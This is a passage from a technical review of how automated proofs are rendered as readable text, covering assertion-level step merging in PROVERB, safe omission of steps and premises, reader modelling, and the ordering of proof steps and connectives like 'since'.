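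Without restrictions, this can produce irrelevant lemmas. Suppose the axioms imply that nothing can belong to class A. Then "every A is an E" and "no A is an E" are both true, because there is no A to make either false. Together they give a very short proof that A is empty, but they don't explain why it is empty. Horridge and colleagues exclude lemmas of this kind. The remaining lemmas are more relevant, but nobody can compare them with the reasoner's own steps, because the reasoner never records its steps.

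### Steps at the assertion level

Natural deduction proofs remain tedious even after a good conversion because their steps are so small, so Huang merged the steps. Huang calls a formula an assertion if the reasoner has assumed it, such as an axiom or a definition, or has already proved it, such as a theorem or an intermediate result. An assertion-level step applies a whole assertion at once. In the Rex derivation, applying the assertion "all dogs are mammals" to "Rex is a dog" merges lines 3 and 4.

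Huang got the idea from studying mathematical textbooks. Their authors occasionally cite a rule of logic such as modus ponens, and very occasionally justify a whole stretch of argument by its similarity to a proof that the reader knows. Mostly they cite a definition or a theorem. For instance, they might derive "a is in F" from "a is in U" and "U is a subset of F" by the definition of subset, which says that U is a subset of F exactly when everything in U is also in F. Written out in full, that single step looks like this:

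| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀S₁,S₂ (S₁ ⊂ S₂ ⇔ ∀x (x ∈ S₁ ⇒ x ∈ S₂)) | definition of subset |
| 2 | U ⊂ F | premise |
| 3 | a ∈ U | premise |
| 4 | U ⊂ F ⇔ ∀x (x ∈ U ⇒ x ∈ F) | instantiation, from 1 |
| 5 | U ⊂ F ⇒ ∀x (x ∈ U ⇒ x ∈ F) | one direction of 4 |
| 6 | ∀x (x ∈ U ⇒ x ∈ F) | modus ponens, from 2 and 5 |
| 7 | a ∈ U ⇒ a ∈ F | instantiation, from 6 |
| 8 | a ∈ F | modus ponens, from 3 and 7 |

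At the assertion level, line 8 follows directly from lines 2 and 3 by the definition of subset, and lines 4 to 7 disappear. People can supply those lines if someone asks, but according to Huang they practically never include them when presenting a proof.

PROVERB stores the merged step as a rule for inferring a ∈ F from a ∈ U and U ⊂ F, for any a, U and F. Huang called such rules domain-specific because they belong to a particular field, in this case set theory, and not to logic in general. In Huang's model, a reasoner learns the rule by working through the eight lines once, dropping the intermediate ones and replacing the particular names with placeholders. Reversing the rule gives two more. If a is in U but not in F, then U is not a subset of F. And if U is a subset of F and a is not in F, then a is not in U.

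Huang stored these rules compactly as trees. The eight lines form one tree, with the conclusion at the root and the definition and premises at the leaves. Each of lines 4 to 8 can serve as the conclusion of a rule. Stopping at line 6, for example, gives a rule that goes from U ⊂ F to "everything in U is in F". A second tree uses the definition in the opposite direction, to prove that one set is a subset of another. One or two trees are enough for almost every assertion Huang tried.

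The method also works outside mathematics. Huang applied it to an axiom from a well-known logic puzzle, which says that every animal either eats all plants or eats all smaller animals that eat some plant. A reasoner can use one resulting rule to conclude that a fox eats a snail if there is a plant the fox does not eat, the snail is smaller than the fox, and the snail eats some plant.

### How PROVERB finds steps to merge

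PROVERB applies its rules to a finished natural deduction proof, before its text planner decides how to present the result. The procedure is fairly simple:

1. Take each line in turn, from the top, and collect the assertions on which it depends.
2. Search the earlier lines that its proof uses for some from which a single stored rule would give this line directly.
3. If the search succeeds, make those lines its new premises and cite the assertion as the reason. If several rules fit, choose the one that removes the most lines.
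4. At the end, delete every line that the conclusion no longer needs.

Huang allowed PROVERB to delete lines that are not the standard expansion of the merged step, because machine proofs are often so convoluted that a program looking only for standard expansions would find few. Huang also considered trying every available assertion on every earlier line. That might find better proofs, but it would amount to proving the theorem again, and the search could easily become unmanageable.

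In the ten-line proof that Rex is a mammal, the procedure would detect that line 10 follows from line 1 by the assertion in line 2. It would then delete lines 3 to 9, including both assumptions and both contradictions, leaving "Rex is a dog, and all dogs are mammals, so Rex is a mammal". This text is certainly better, but the four-line direct proof would have produced the same one.

Huang later found a more direct way to reach the assertion level. In unit resolution, one of the two clauses the prover combines is a single literal. For example, combining "Rex is a dog" with "x is not a dog, or x is a mammal" gives "Rex is a mammal", which is the same step as applying "all dogs are mammals" to Rex. Huang showed that, under certain conditions on the starting clauses, a unit resolution corresponds to applying a definition or theorem. Conversion then involves few arbitrary choices, and more of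 the prover's steps remain recognisable.

Two later systems, TRAMP and Otterfier, also produced assertion-level proofs. By 2013 nobody maintained them, and Blanchette reported that they could hardly be installed on modern machines.

### How much the proofs shrink

The published examples come from elementary group theory. The first two rows of the table concern the theorem about inverses in a subgroup, and the third the theorem that a subgroup has the same unit element as the group that contains it.

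| Proof | Lines before | Lines after | What the program merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverses, Huang | 19 | 10 | uses of a definition or hypothesis |
| Inverses, Lingenfelder | 16 | 11 | instantiation and simple logical steps |
| Unit element, Huang | 134 | 15 | uses of a definition or theorem |

Lingenfelder's proof shrinks to nine lines if the reader accepts without proof that e is in S. Huang's thesis gives the length of the last example as 16 lines rather than 15, probably because it counts the restatement of the theorem at the end. Eleven of the 15 lines are at the assertion level. Most of the others introduce or discharge assumptions, which a writer would normally mention anyway.

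Huang (1994) reports that *PROVERB* typically shortens neatly written proofs to about a third of their length. The largest reductions come from proofs that are mostly direct but full of machine-made detours. PROVERB does poorly on long proofs that are mainly indirect, because most of their lines serve only to derive a contradiction and an assertion-level rule has little to match. It removes about a third of the lines from these proofs, and most of the remaining lines are still small logical steps. The Rex proof collapses only because its conclusion happens to follow from the premises in one step.

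A formal proof cut by two-thirds is still longer than its equivalent in ordinary mathematical writing. Huang cited reports that proofs grow by a factor of 10 to 20 when people formalise them in systems like Automath, an early language for machine-checkable mathematics. For harder problems, experts had conjectured factors of 5,000 to 10,000.

### Can a reader undo the merging?

Huang also expanded the 15-line proof by replacing each merged step with its standard expansion. The result had 43 lines, compared with 134 before PROVERB shortened it. Merging steps therefore accounts for only 28 of the 119 lines removed. The other 91 disappeared because PROVERB replaced roundabout arguments with more direct ones. Those lines may include detours by the prover as well as detours that an earlier conversion added, and readers can't tell which from the short proof.

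A reader can recover the original lines from a merged step only under fairly strict conditions. The step must name the assertion and the premises, and these, together with the conclusion, must determine what replaces the assertion's variables. The original lines must also have been the standard expansion. The subset step names everything necessary, so a reader who knows that the original was standard can restore lines 4 to 7 exactly. For a reader who doesn't know this, the same step could equally stand for an argument that assumed a was not in F and reached a contradiction.

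It is harder to tell which proof the text replaced when a rule is used in reverse. "U is a subset of F and a is not in F, so a is not in U" might replace a proof that used the contrapositive in one step or one that assumed a was in U and derived a contradiction, and neither is obviously the standard version.

A reader can still expand any of PROVERB's merged steps into some valid argument, because a valid argument supports every stored rule. The short proof therefore establishes the theorem as well as the long one does. An auditor who needs the prover's actual steps would have to keep the original lines, perhaps in a display that expands each merged step on request.

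Merging can also hide how the proof used a definition. The definition of a unit element justifies four of the 15 lines. Two state that the unit element belongs to the set, and two state that multiplying by it changes nothing. Merging causes no confusion here, because each conclusion shows which part of the definition the step used.

The subgroup theorem is a harder case. In the English version Huang suggested for the ten-line proof, e is in S "according to our hypothesis", and then a⁻¹ is in S "again according to our hypothesis". The English omits what replaces x and y in each application, although the proof depends on those substitutions. The formal version lists "a is in S" twice among the premises of the first application, which shows that a replaces both x and y. A reader of the English has to work this out by matching the preceding equation, a·a⁻¹ = e, against the hypothesis. This is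 manageable in a five-sentence proof, but it would be much harder if the equation were a page back.

The problem grows when one step merges several assertions. Horridge and colleagues give an example from a real ontology, whose axioms imply, absurdly, that nothing can be a person:

- No person is a movie.
- Everything R-rated belongs to a certain class of movies.
- A thing is R-rated exactly when it has a thriller script or all its violence levels are high.
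- Anything that has a violence level is a movie.

Some people doubted that the conclusion followed. It depends on the definition of "R-rated", which includes anything that has no violence level other than high. A thing with no violence level at all meets this definition, so it counts as R-rated and is therefore a movie. Things that do have a violence level are also movies. So everything is a movie, and nothing can be a person. A text that gave only the axioms and the conclusion would state a valid inference and omit no premise, but many readers would not see how the definition led to the conclusion.

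### Textbooks and human reasoning

PROVERB's designer aimed for proofs at the level of abstraction found in textbooks. This is a sensible goal for readability, but resemblance to a textbook is weak evidence of faithfulness, which depends on what the prover did rather than on how mathematicians write. In the 134-line example, removing the detours made the text more like a textbook proof but less faithful to the derivation.

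An awkward text may even be more faithful to the machine proof. Blanchette's direct proof that the tail of a list is no longer than the list itself uses a function that removes the first n elements. Blanchette remarked that people would most likely avoid this detour, but the outside prover's proof used it, and a smoother text would hide that.

Textbook style may indirectly help readers notice a false premise, because they are more likely to check a proof they can follow. PROVERB's output offered only part of this benefit, since Huang conceded that it was still tedious and inflexible compared with a textbook. Huang mainly blamed the lack of any record of the proof's overall plan, without which the program could not distinguish crucial steps from unimportant details.

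Some researchers have defended the move to natural deduction by arguing that it resembles human thought. Lingenfelder and Präcklein wrote that its inventors designed it to approximate intuitive reasoning as closely as possible. Huang modelled PROVERB partly on the psychological hypothesis that people reason with a natural logic. Blanchette and colleagues preferred the assertion level and said that people reason mostly at that level.

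Horridge and colleagues objected that nobody knows whether natural deduction mimics human reasoning. Some psychologists think people apply mental rules of inference. Others think people build mental models of situations in which the premises hold, then check whether the conclusion holds in them. The question remained open even for simple everyday deductions. Horridge and colleagues also cited research in which relatively untrained people solved surprisingly complex puzzles, apparently without a complete set of deduction rules. They added that even if natural deduction matched human thought, it might still make poor explanations, since people such as medical specialists would need training to read it.

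The objection weakens the case for replacing the prover's proof with one that matches how people think, but a converted proof is still valid, and being able to check it in Isabelle is still an advantage. It applies less to the assertion level than to the small rules of natural deduction, because Huang's evidence for the assertion level was how mathematicians write, and that evidence holds however they think. But those mathematicians were writing for students of mathematics, and a style that suits those students may not suit someone trying to find out why an ontology implies that no people can exist.

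## Leaving steps and premises out

Once a renderer has a proof of manageable length, it still has to decide which lines to print. The one-sentence version of the Rex proof lost little by dropping line 3, an instantiation, but a good deal by dropping line 6, the assumption that Rex is not exceptional, and the words "by default". Even a fuller text that states the default rule can have the second fault:

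> Rex is a dog, and all dogs are mammals, so Rex is a mammal. Mammals are warm-blooded unless they are exceptional, so Rex is warm-blooded.

An attentive reader will notice that the argument works only if Rex is not exceptional, and will fill in that missing statement (line 6). But the reader can't tell whether somebody examined Rex or the reasoner merely found no evidence of an exception. Restoring "by default" at the end would largely repair the text, even without line 6.

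### When an omission is safe

A renderer can safely leave out a line for a given reader if that reader can recover both the line and its status in the derivation from what the text states and what they already know. Let T be the statements in the text, K the reader's knowledge, and d the number of steps the reader will take without help. The reader can recover a line if it follows from T and K together in at most d steps.

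Line 3 passes easily because it follows from line 2 by one instantiation. Line 5, the default rule about mammals, is a premise that does not follow from the other lines, so a reader can recover it only if K already contains it or something that implies it.

Some premises are still safe to drop, such as "all dogs are mammals", which almost any adult can supply. Some steps are not safe to drop, even though a reader could in principle restore every step by proving the theorem again. If a text kept only the premises and the theorem, a perfect reasoner could fill in the proof, but everyone else would face a research problem, so d has to be small.

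The right step size depends on the reader. Dietrich and Buckley (2008), in *Verification of human-level proof steps in mathematics education*, worked on the reverse task, with a program that fills in the steps students leave out of their proofs. One exercise asked students to prove that two sets of pairs, (R∘S)⁻¹ and S⁻¹∘R⁻¹, are equal. A student began by taking an arbitrary pair in the first set. The tutor marked this correct, although the student had not mentioned that equal sets are subsets of each other, that this was the start of one direction, or that the other direction remained to be proved. To interpret such a step, the program searches forward from the current state of the proof, up to a limit on how many steps a student may leave implicit. Dietrich and Buckley wanted that limit to come from a model of the student's experience. If several ways of filling a gap fit what the student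 wrote, the program keeps them all until a later step rules some out.

When the readable version of a proof omits a step or premise, the reader may fill the gap incorrectly. Ben-Naim, David and Hunter (2026) point out in *Elucidating Arguments Maps in Propositional Logic* that most real-world arguments leave some premises or claims implicit, and that an analyst who identifies the missing parts may then have to edit the explicit ones too. The program that translates the proof has the missing premise on record, but the reader has to infer it, as the analyst does.

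### Exceptions left unsaid

It can be reasonable to drop even a premise like line 6. In *Argument-based explanation of logic programs*, Bench-Capon, Lowes and McEnery discuss a rule that classes a man as old if he is over 70, unless he is Tibetan, on the supposition that Tibetans live exceptionally long. If a user asks why John is old, a program that recites its proof will answer that John is a man, that John is 80, that 80 is greater than 70, and that it cannot show that John is Tibetan. Most people would be content with John's age. They concluded that, outside mathematics and formal logic, people want an argument rather than a proof. An argument only has to convince the person who receives it, so it doesn't have to treat all its premises alike, as a proof does.

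In their system, the programmer labels each condition in a rule by its role: the class of thing the rule covers, a piece of data, a test on the data, or an exception. The program ignores these labels while it reasons and uses them afterwards to plan the text. For John it produces three sentences, which give his age, the rule about being over 70, and the fact that he is not Tibetan. It omits the comparison of 80 with 70 and states "John is a man" only on request. Bench-Capon and colleagues suggested that the rule and the exception could also be left out until requested.

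The program only failed to prove that John is Tibetan, so the sentence "John is not Tibetan" claims more than the program established. Bench-Capon and colleagues adapted the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme for laying out arguments, which included a place for qualifiers such as "presumably". They left out the qualifiers because ordinary logic programs contain nothing that corresponds to them. As a result, the text keeps the premise but presents it as an established fact, as a text about Rex would if it reported line 6 as a finding.

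Withholding an exception until the reader asks about it also assumes that the reader knows to ask. John's doctor may know that John is Tibetan but have no reason to mention it, having never heard that the rule treats Tibetans differently. The stakes are higher in the other example, a fictional nationality law that makes Abel a citizen of Eden unless he is a murderer or an exile. The program reports that Abel is neither, again only because it could not prove otherwise. An official who assumes that this has been checked might not check it.

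### What people write, and what the prover leaves out

Human translations offer some evidence about how much of a proof readers need. Holland-Minkley and colleagues took fourteen Nuprl proofs of basic facts about integer arithmetic and asked nine people to put them into English. Some were Nuprl experts, and others had never seen its notation. They produced 52 translations containing 352 sentences, which the researchers matched with the steps of the formal proofs. Each step is one Nuprl command, called a tactic.

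Of the 280 matchings, 64% paired one step with one sentence, and only four paired a step with no sentence. Participants did leave out the steps of a case that closely resembled an earlier one, replacing them with a remark such as "The second case is symmetric." Holland-Minkley and colleagues concluded that tactic steps are about the size of human ones.

People look reluctant to omit anything in these figures partly because the tactics had already hidden most of the detail. The task also favoured a close translation, because participants had the proof in front of them and the proofs came from a library whose creators had aimed for readability.

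The more general finding was a gap between what a reasoner needs to show that an inference is correct and what a person needs to understand why. The Nuprl proof contains material useful only to the prover, such as whether each expression is well formed. But it may not record that a case ends in a contradiction, which a human writer would normally mention. To check for a contradiction, the renderer retrieves the primitive proof, the layer of small steps beneath the tactics, and looks for "false" among the hypotheses. It needs to inspect only the part beneath the end of that case.

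Parallel cases are harder to detect. Two cases that use the same tactics may rest on different reasoning, because a tactic such as Auto, which searches for a proof, can produce different primitive steps in each. If the first few steps of two cases look alike, the method calls for Nuprl to rerun the reasoning from one case on the other. The text omits the second case as analogous only if this succeeds. The test misses some parallel cases, which makes the text longer than necessary but not wrong.

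Holland-Minkley and colleagues had only a rough rule for deciding what is trivial. Their renderer treats a step as trivial if it follows from Auto, on the grounds that Nuprl users run Auto when the rest of an argument has become obvious to them. This assumes that what is obvious to the proof's author is also obvious to the reader. They left a proper model of the reader for future work.

They ran the renderer on 37 proofs and judged every text accurate and readable. Their published sample, however, omits at least two things that some readers would need. Its theorem states that, when subtraction stops at zero, subtracting b and then c gives the same result as subtracting b + c, where c is a natural number. The formal proof cites three lemmas, but the English names only two. The missing lemma states that adding a number to the larger of two numbers gives the same result as adding it to both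 and then taking the larger. Anyone can supply that fact, but a Nuprl user who wanted to know which proofs depend on the lemma, perhaps before changing it, would get the wrong answer from the text.

The other omission is in the last case, which assumes that −c is greater than 0. The formal proof establishes that c = 0 and substitutes this value. The English version leaves out c = 0 and includes only the claim that the expression can be rewritten. A careful reader may fill the gap by noticing that c is a natural number, so −c cannot be greater than 0 and the case never arises. That argument is sound and simpler, but it isn't the one in the formal proof.

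### Predicting what the reader will infer

Many researchers thought the commoner fault was saying too much. Fehrer and Horacek (1997), in *Exploiting the Addressee's Inferential Capabilities in Presenting Mathematical Proofs*, complained that proof presenters spell out a good deal that readers would more naturally infer from a shorter text. A method for finding the shorter text already existed. Horacek (1991), in *Exploiting Conversational Implicature for Generating Concise Explanations*, applied it to an expert system that assigns employees to offices. Suppose a user asks why person A is in room B and not in room C. The full explanation has five parts:

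1. Group leaders must be in single rooms.
2. A is a group leader.
3. B is a single room.
4. C is a double room.
5. A is in room B.

The question itself presupposes the last of these. To cut the rest, the program simulates the inferences that a reader will make on the assumption that the answer is relevant to the question. It has three rules for doing so:

- If the answer states something new about one of two comparable things in the question and nothing about the other, the reader infers that it is false of the other.
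- If the answer states a general rule, the reader infers that the rule applies to whatever the question mentioned, so far as this fits what the reader believes.
- If the answer states a fact, and the reader knows exactly one general rule that the fact could trigger and that bears on the question, the reader infers that this rule is the reason.

The program tries the shortest candidate texts first. It accepts a text if the reader would read, already know or infer every part of the full explanation, and would not infer anything contradictory. The text must always include any general rule the reader doesn't know, because nobody can guess the relevance of an unfamiliar rule.

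| Reader | Already knows | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Local employee | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Group leaders must be in single rooms. |
| Novice | 5 | Group leaders must be in single rooms. |
| Office-planning expert | 1, 5 | A is a group leader. |

The local employee and the novice get the same sentence, but the novice has to infer much more from it. The novice must infer that A is a group leader, because A is the only person in the question, and therefore that B is a single room and C, by contrast, is not. Horacek acknowledged that the novice can conclude C is a double room only if the office has no third kind of room.

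The novice believes "A is a group leader" only because the answer would otherwise be pointless, not because it follows from the rule about group leaders. If the system is wrong about A's job, the novice picks up the error without having read it. Stating the fact explicitly would make it easier for an auditor to notice and check.

The method would also accept a text that omits line 6 of the Rex derivation. A reader who knows that Rex is a dog, and is told only that mammals are warm-blooded unless they are exceptional, will infer that Rex is a mammal and is not exceptional. The program would accept the text because the reader then has every part of the explanation, but the reader would take line 6 for a fact. The program checks whether the reader will believe a statement but cannot represent the system's basis for it.

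Omissions that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A reader can restore "all dogs are mammals" from "Rex is a dog, so Rex is a mammal", and "Rex is a mammal" from "Rex is a dog, and all dogs are mammals". A program that tested each line against the full text would approve both deletions, leaving only "Rex is a dog". With a less familiar animal, the reader might then be unable to restore either line. Testing whole texts, as Horacek did, avoids the problem, but the number of candidates doubles with every line. Five lines give 32 selections, and even Huang's 15-line proof about unit elements gives 32,768, so a program can't try them all for a long proof. Horacek (1998), in *Generating Inference-Rich Discourse Through Revisions of RST-Trees*, instead started from a complete plan for the text and revised it with short-cuts suited to the reader.

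Horacek (2017), in *Requirements for Conceptual Representations of Explanations*, considered the individual short-cuts fairly well understood. They include omitting the general rule in a simple inference, as in "Rex is a dog, so Rex is a mammal", and not expanding a definition that the reader has mastered. How to combine several of them in one text was still largely an open question. Horacek also wanted the renderer to split an assertion-level step up again if it hides a kind of reasoning that people find hard, such as arguing from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". An example is "U is a subset of F and a is not in F, so a is not in U".

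Horacek distinguished leaving something implicit, because the reader is expected to infer it, from deciding not to convey it at all. A renderer would drop line 3 of the Rex derivation because the reader can be expected to supply it, but it may drop line 6 simply because that line is classed as unimportant. The text omits the line in both cases, so the reader cannot tell which reason applies.

### Letting the reader ask

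All these methods rely on a guess about what the reader knows, which may be wrong. *Macroplanning with a Cognitive Architecture for the Adaptive Explanation of Proofs* (Fiedler, 1998) proposed a renderer called P.rex that revises its guess as it goes. It stores some steps with several justifications, from a single application of a lemma down to the small rules of natural deduction, and gives the most abstract one that, by its current guess, the reader knows. If the reader doesn't know the premises of a step, it explains those first.

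Fiedler took the model of the reader from ACT-R, a theory of human cognition. Each fact i in the reader's memory has an activation

A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji

where B_i falls logarithmically while the fact goes unused, and the sum adds support from associated items, each with a weight W_j and a strength of association S_ji. If the activation drops below a threshold, P.rex treats the fact as forgotten. This addresses a problem that PROVERB left open when it relied on the reader to remember that U is a subset of F. With a model of forgetting, a planner can estimate when to repeat the premise.

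Fiedler's example is a proof that a belongs to the union of U and V, given that it belongs to U or V. If P.rex's model of the reader's knowledge includes a certain lemma about unions, it just cites the lemma. If the reader then asks why this follows, P.rex lowers the lemma's activation, deletes its record that the reader has accepted the conclusion, and explains the two cases separately. P.rex was only a design in 1998, but Fiedler's later *Dialog-Driven Adaptation of Explanations of Proofs* presents it as a system that readers could interrupt at any time.

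P.rex is designed for readers who know the rules of natural deduction, so it has no simpler explanation for the medical specialists Horridge and colleagues had in mind. Asking also works better for missing steps than for missing premises. A reader who can't follow a jump will ask about it, but one who already believes that all mammals are warm-blooded will find "Rex is a mammal, so Rex is warm-blooded" clear and have no reason to ask the question that would reveal line 6.

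### Gaps in mathematicians' proofs

This may seem too strict, since mathematicians constantly skip steps and nobody accuses them of misreporting their proofs. Avigad defended the standard view that a written proof can have as many gaps as its readers will tolerate, provided there is a derivation that, as Alama and Kahle put it, has no gaps.

In 2003 Don Fallis distinguished several kinds of gap in proofs. In an enthymematic gap, the author has worked through the missing steps but leaves them out. In an untraversed gap, the author has never worked through them in detail. An inferential gap is a mistake, because the argument the author has in mind is not a proof. Fallis argued that mathematicians knowingly accept some untraversed gaps, including some that nobody has ever filled. Line Edslev Andersen interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and concluded in 2020 that refereeing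 limits the number of certain deliberate gaps in published proofs.

When a renderer only deletes lines from a complete derivation, every gap is what Fallis calls enthymematic, because the prover has worked through the missing steps. By this classification, the renderer is in a better position than many mathematicians. Anyone with access to the derivation can look up what is missing, which is enough for a reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true.

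Mathematicians leave steps out of their proofs, and any valid argument can fill the gaps. Their practice is therefore a weaker justification for omitting steps from a rendered machine proof when readers, such as auditors, need the machine's actual steps. Mathematicians also write for colleagues who share their training, so they can judge fairly well what their readers will find obvious. A renderer has to rely on substitutes for that judgment, such as whether the Auto tactic can prove a step.

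Mathematicians leave out steps more freely than hypotheses. If a proof works only for finite groups, a referee will expect the word "finite" in the theorem. The premises left unstated are mostly ones the whole field takes for granted, such as the axioms of set theory, or ones the author declared at the start of the book. Users of a knowledge base have no such background to rely on, and could not guess that its rule about old age makes an exception for Tibetans.

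ClamNL partly remedies this. It drops axioms from the body of a proof because Alexoudi and colleagues classed them as mathematically uninteresting, but it prints a table at the end of every axiom the proof used. For the Rex derivation, such a table would need only four entries, for lines 1, 2, 5 and 6, with line 6 marked as an assumption the reasoner adopted for lack of contrary evidence.

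## Putting a branching proof into one order

A table of axioms at the end of a text shows which axioms the proof uses, but not which step uses each one. The sentences have to show that, and they come one after another, whereas a derivation branches. Researchers call choosing an order for the steps "linearisation".

### Counting the orders

*Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial* (Pak, 2014) treats a derivation as a graph with an arrow from each line to every line that uses it. An order of the lines is valid if every arrow points forward.

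The figure of 315 valid orders for the Rex derivation comes from a short calculation. Line 8 must come last of all eight lines, line 4 must come last of the four lines in its own strand, and lines 3 and 7 must each follow the one line they use. One arrangement in eight meets the first of these conditions, one in four the second, and one in two each of the others:

8! / (8 × 4 × 2 × 2) = 40,320 / 128 = 315

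The shortcut works because no line of this derivation supports more than one other line. Most of the 315 orders jump back and forth between strands. If each strand has to be finished before the next one starts, only 12 orders remain, because the three strands that meet at line 8 can be arranged in six ways, and for each of those, the two strands that meet at line 4 can be arranged in two.

Pak's main example, a 17-step proof that the inverse of a product in a field is the product of the inverses, has 359,598 valid orders. It is written in the style of Mizar, a proof assistant whose language imitates mathematical English. In Mizar, the word "then" means that a step uses the statement immediately before it. Pak assumes that such steps are easier to follow because the reader has at least one premise in view. An order that Pak prints as an example of illegibility has only one such step. The most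 such steps any order has is 12, and only 16 orders have that many.

Other reasonable measures conflict with each other. Mizar needs a label on any statement that a later, non-adjacent step uses, and the fewest labels possible here is three. The smallest possible total distance between premises and their uses is 38 lines, but every order with only three labels has a total of at least 41. Pak also proved that maximising the "then" steps is NP-complete, so for long proofs a program will usually have to settle for a good order rather than the best one.

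### PROVERB's text planner

By the time PROVERB starts to order a proof, it has already merged the small steps. Its planner then works on one subproof at a time, beginning with the whole proof, and repeats a simple cycle:

1. If the subproof fits a pattern that has a standard way of being told, split it into smaller subproofs and add the sentences that connect them.
2. Otherwise, present one more conclusion from premises that the text has already given.

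Twelve of the patterns in the first step concern particular kinds of proof. For an argument by cases, the planner first presents the proof that F or G holds, then the case that assumes F, then the case that assumes G, whatever order the prover followed. The planner announces the split in advance in one version of this pattern but not in another. When a definition has several conditions, the planner presents their proofs in the definition's order.

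Many subproofs fit no such pattern, so Huang gave the planner three principles for arranging them. The planner follows the order in which the prover worked, if that was recorded. Otherwise it stays with the current subject, and as a last resort it puts shorter subproofs before longer ones. Huang took the last principle from the psycholinguist Willem Levelt, who argued that speakers who describe the short branch first don't have to remember where to return for as long.

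Putting shorter branches first may not suit proofs, because the reader has to remember the first branch's conclusion until the second branch is finished. Huang's 1989 design put longer subproofs first, to keep conclusions close to where the proof uses them. That order works better for the Rex derivation, because it would put the assumption that Rex is not exceptional immediately before line 8, the only line that uses it, rather than at the start.

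To stay with the current subject, the planner keeps track of what Huang calls the local focus, the conclusion it presented last. It looks for lines that use this conclusion and whose other premises the text has already given, then selects the one that introduces the fewest new objects and shares the most objects with the local focus. If the text has just stated P(a,b) and the planner could next derive Q(a,b) or R(b,c), it selects Q(a,b), because R(b,c) would introduce c. Huang acknowledged that the method is crude, since it gives every object in the local focus equal weight.

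In *Proof Verbalization as an Application of NLG* (natural-language generation), Huang and Fiedler (1997) describe a later version that still combines the two kinds of planning. They report that it works particularly well on textbook-sized examples.

### One proof from tree to text

Huang's published example is the theorem that the unit element e of a group F equals the unit element e′ of its subgroup U. The proof takes an element u of U, shows that e and e′ both solve the equation u·x = u in F, and concludes that they are equal because the equation has only one solution. The table lists the 15 sentences of PROVERB's text in order, with the earlier sentences that each one depends on in the derivation.

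| Sentence | Statement | Depends on | Reason in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F is a group with unit e; U is a subgroup with unit e′ | – | assumption |
| 2 | e′ is in U | 1 | definition of unit element |
| 3 | U has an element | 2 | "therefore" |
| 4 | u is such an element | – | assumption |
| 5 | u·e′ = u | 1, 4 | definition of unit element |
| 6 | U is a subset of F | 1 | U is a subgroup of F |
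| 7 | u is in F | 4, 6 | "therefore" |
| 8 | e′ is in F | 2, 6 | "similarly"; e′ is in U |
| 9 | F is a semigroup | 1 | F is a group |
| 10 | e′ solves u·x = u | 5, 7, 8, 9 | u·e′ = u |
| 11 | u·e = u | 1, 7 | e is a unit element of F |
| 12 | e is in F | 1 | e is a unit element of F |
| 13 | e solves u·x = u | 7, 9, 11, 12 | u is in F |
| 14 | e′ = e | 1, 10, 13 | F is a group; uniqueness of solution |
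| 15 | The result does not depend on the choice of u | 3, 14 | – |

The theorem is an "if" statement, so the planner states the assumptions first. The next part of the proof uses an arbitrarily chosen element. The planner detects this pattern and splits the rest into a proof that U has an element (sentences 2 and 3) and a proof of the result for that element (sentences 4 to 14).

After sentence 4, two subproofs remain, one showing that e′ solves the equation and one showing the same for e. The planner has no record of which the prover completed first, so it uses the local focus. The next statement could be either u·e′ = u or "U is a subset of F", and the planner selects u·e′ = u because sentence 4 was about u. That statement belongs only to the subproof about e′, so that subproof comes first. "U is a subset of F" does not appear until sentence 6, although it depends on nothing after sentence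 1.

Other orders would have been just as valid. In *Planning Argumentative Texts*, Huang printed a version of the same text with sentences 7 and 8 swapped, so that "therefore" introduces the statement about e′ and "similarly" introduces the one about u.

### What "therefore" and "since" attach to

Words such as "therefore", "hence" and "since" show that one statement depends on another. "Therefore" normally refers to the sentence before it, but a step with two premises can come right after only one of them. In sentence 7, "therefore" refers to "U is a subset of F", and the reader has to remember from sentence 4 that u is in U.

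"Since" can mislead more seriously, because it seems to give the whole reason. Sentence 13 concludes that e solves the equation "since" u is in F, but u could be in F without e solving the equation. Sentence 13 omits the most important premise, u·e = u, which comes from sentence 11.

This happens because PROVERB chooses which premises to name by how likely the reader is to have forgotten them. It checks how long ago the text last mentioned a premise and whether the premise belongs to the current part of the proof. It omits premises that were mentioned recently in the current part and restates those that were mentioned long ago in another part. For the rest, it looks for a hint elsewhere in the sentence, such as the words "unit element" in the name of a definition. "Since" therefore introduces a reminder, and the premise after it may be the least important one. The derived steps in this proof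 use 26 premises, and the text names eight of them after "since".

Restating all four premises of sentence 13 would add about ten words. If the sentences are numbered, "By 7, 9, 11 and 12, e solves u·x = u" gives every dependency and is no longer than the original, but the reader has to look back at four sentences to understand it.

Numbering the assumptions in a proof helps only if the text cites the numbers. Felty and Hager tested their program on a puzzle in which a queen paints a white dot on the forehead of each of two advisors and tells them that at least one of them has a white dot. The first advisor, who can see the second, says she does not know the colour of her own dot. The second can then work out that hers is white. The shorter of the two explanations numbers its three assumptions but never refers to the numbers. It derives that the first advisor knows her own dot is white, then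 continues "Hence, we have a contradiction." The contradiction is with assumption 3, that she does not know, so the text could have said "This contradicts assumption 3", which is also shorter.

In Mizar, a step without a label can support only the next step, so readers know they can forget it after that. A utility distributed with Mizar also points out premises that a step does not need. English has no such conventions, and a planner that groups sentences by subject makes dependencies even harder to follow, because readers may assume that neighbouring statements about one object support each other.

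### Assumptions with no visible end

A formal proof shows exactly which lines depend on a temporary assumption. Prose usually marks where the assumption begins, with "assume" or "suppose", but often doesn't mark where it ends.

Felty and Hager's first example, a short theorem, has this problem. The first assumption in the text is that a relation R holds between everything and itself, and the second is that a property P holds of everything to which a bears R. From these it follows that a has P. The last sentence then concludes that, "since a was arbitrary", any x has P if everything to which x bears R has P. The second assumption has become the "if" part of this statement, so the statement no longer depends on it. It still depends on the first assumption, but the wording does not distinguish the two. Someone who copied out the last sentence as the theorem would have a false statement, because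 it can fail when R does not hold between everything and itself. Adding "under the first assumption" would prevent this.

Nested assumptions are harder to follow. The ten-line indirect proof about Rex contains the line "So Rex is not a dog", which holds only while the proof is assuming that Rex is not a mammal. Read alone, it contradicts the first line. In Fitch notation for natural deduction, a box around all the lines that an assumption governs prevents this confusion. Indentation can mark the same lines in text without adding words, but it breaks up the paragraphs and is lost when someone quotes a single line. Repeating the condition, as in "if Rex is not a mammal, Rex is not a dog", keeps the condition in a quoted line but adds a clause to every affected sentence.

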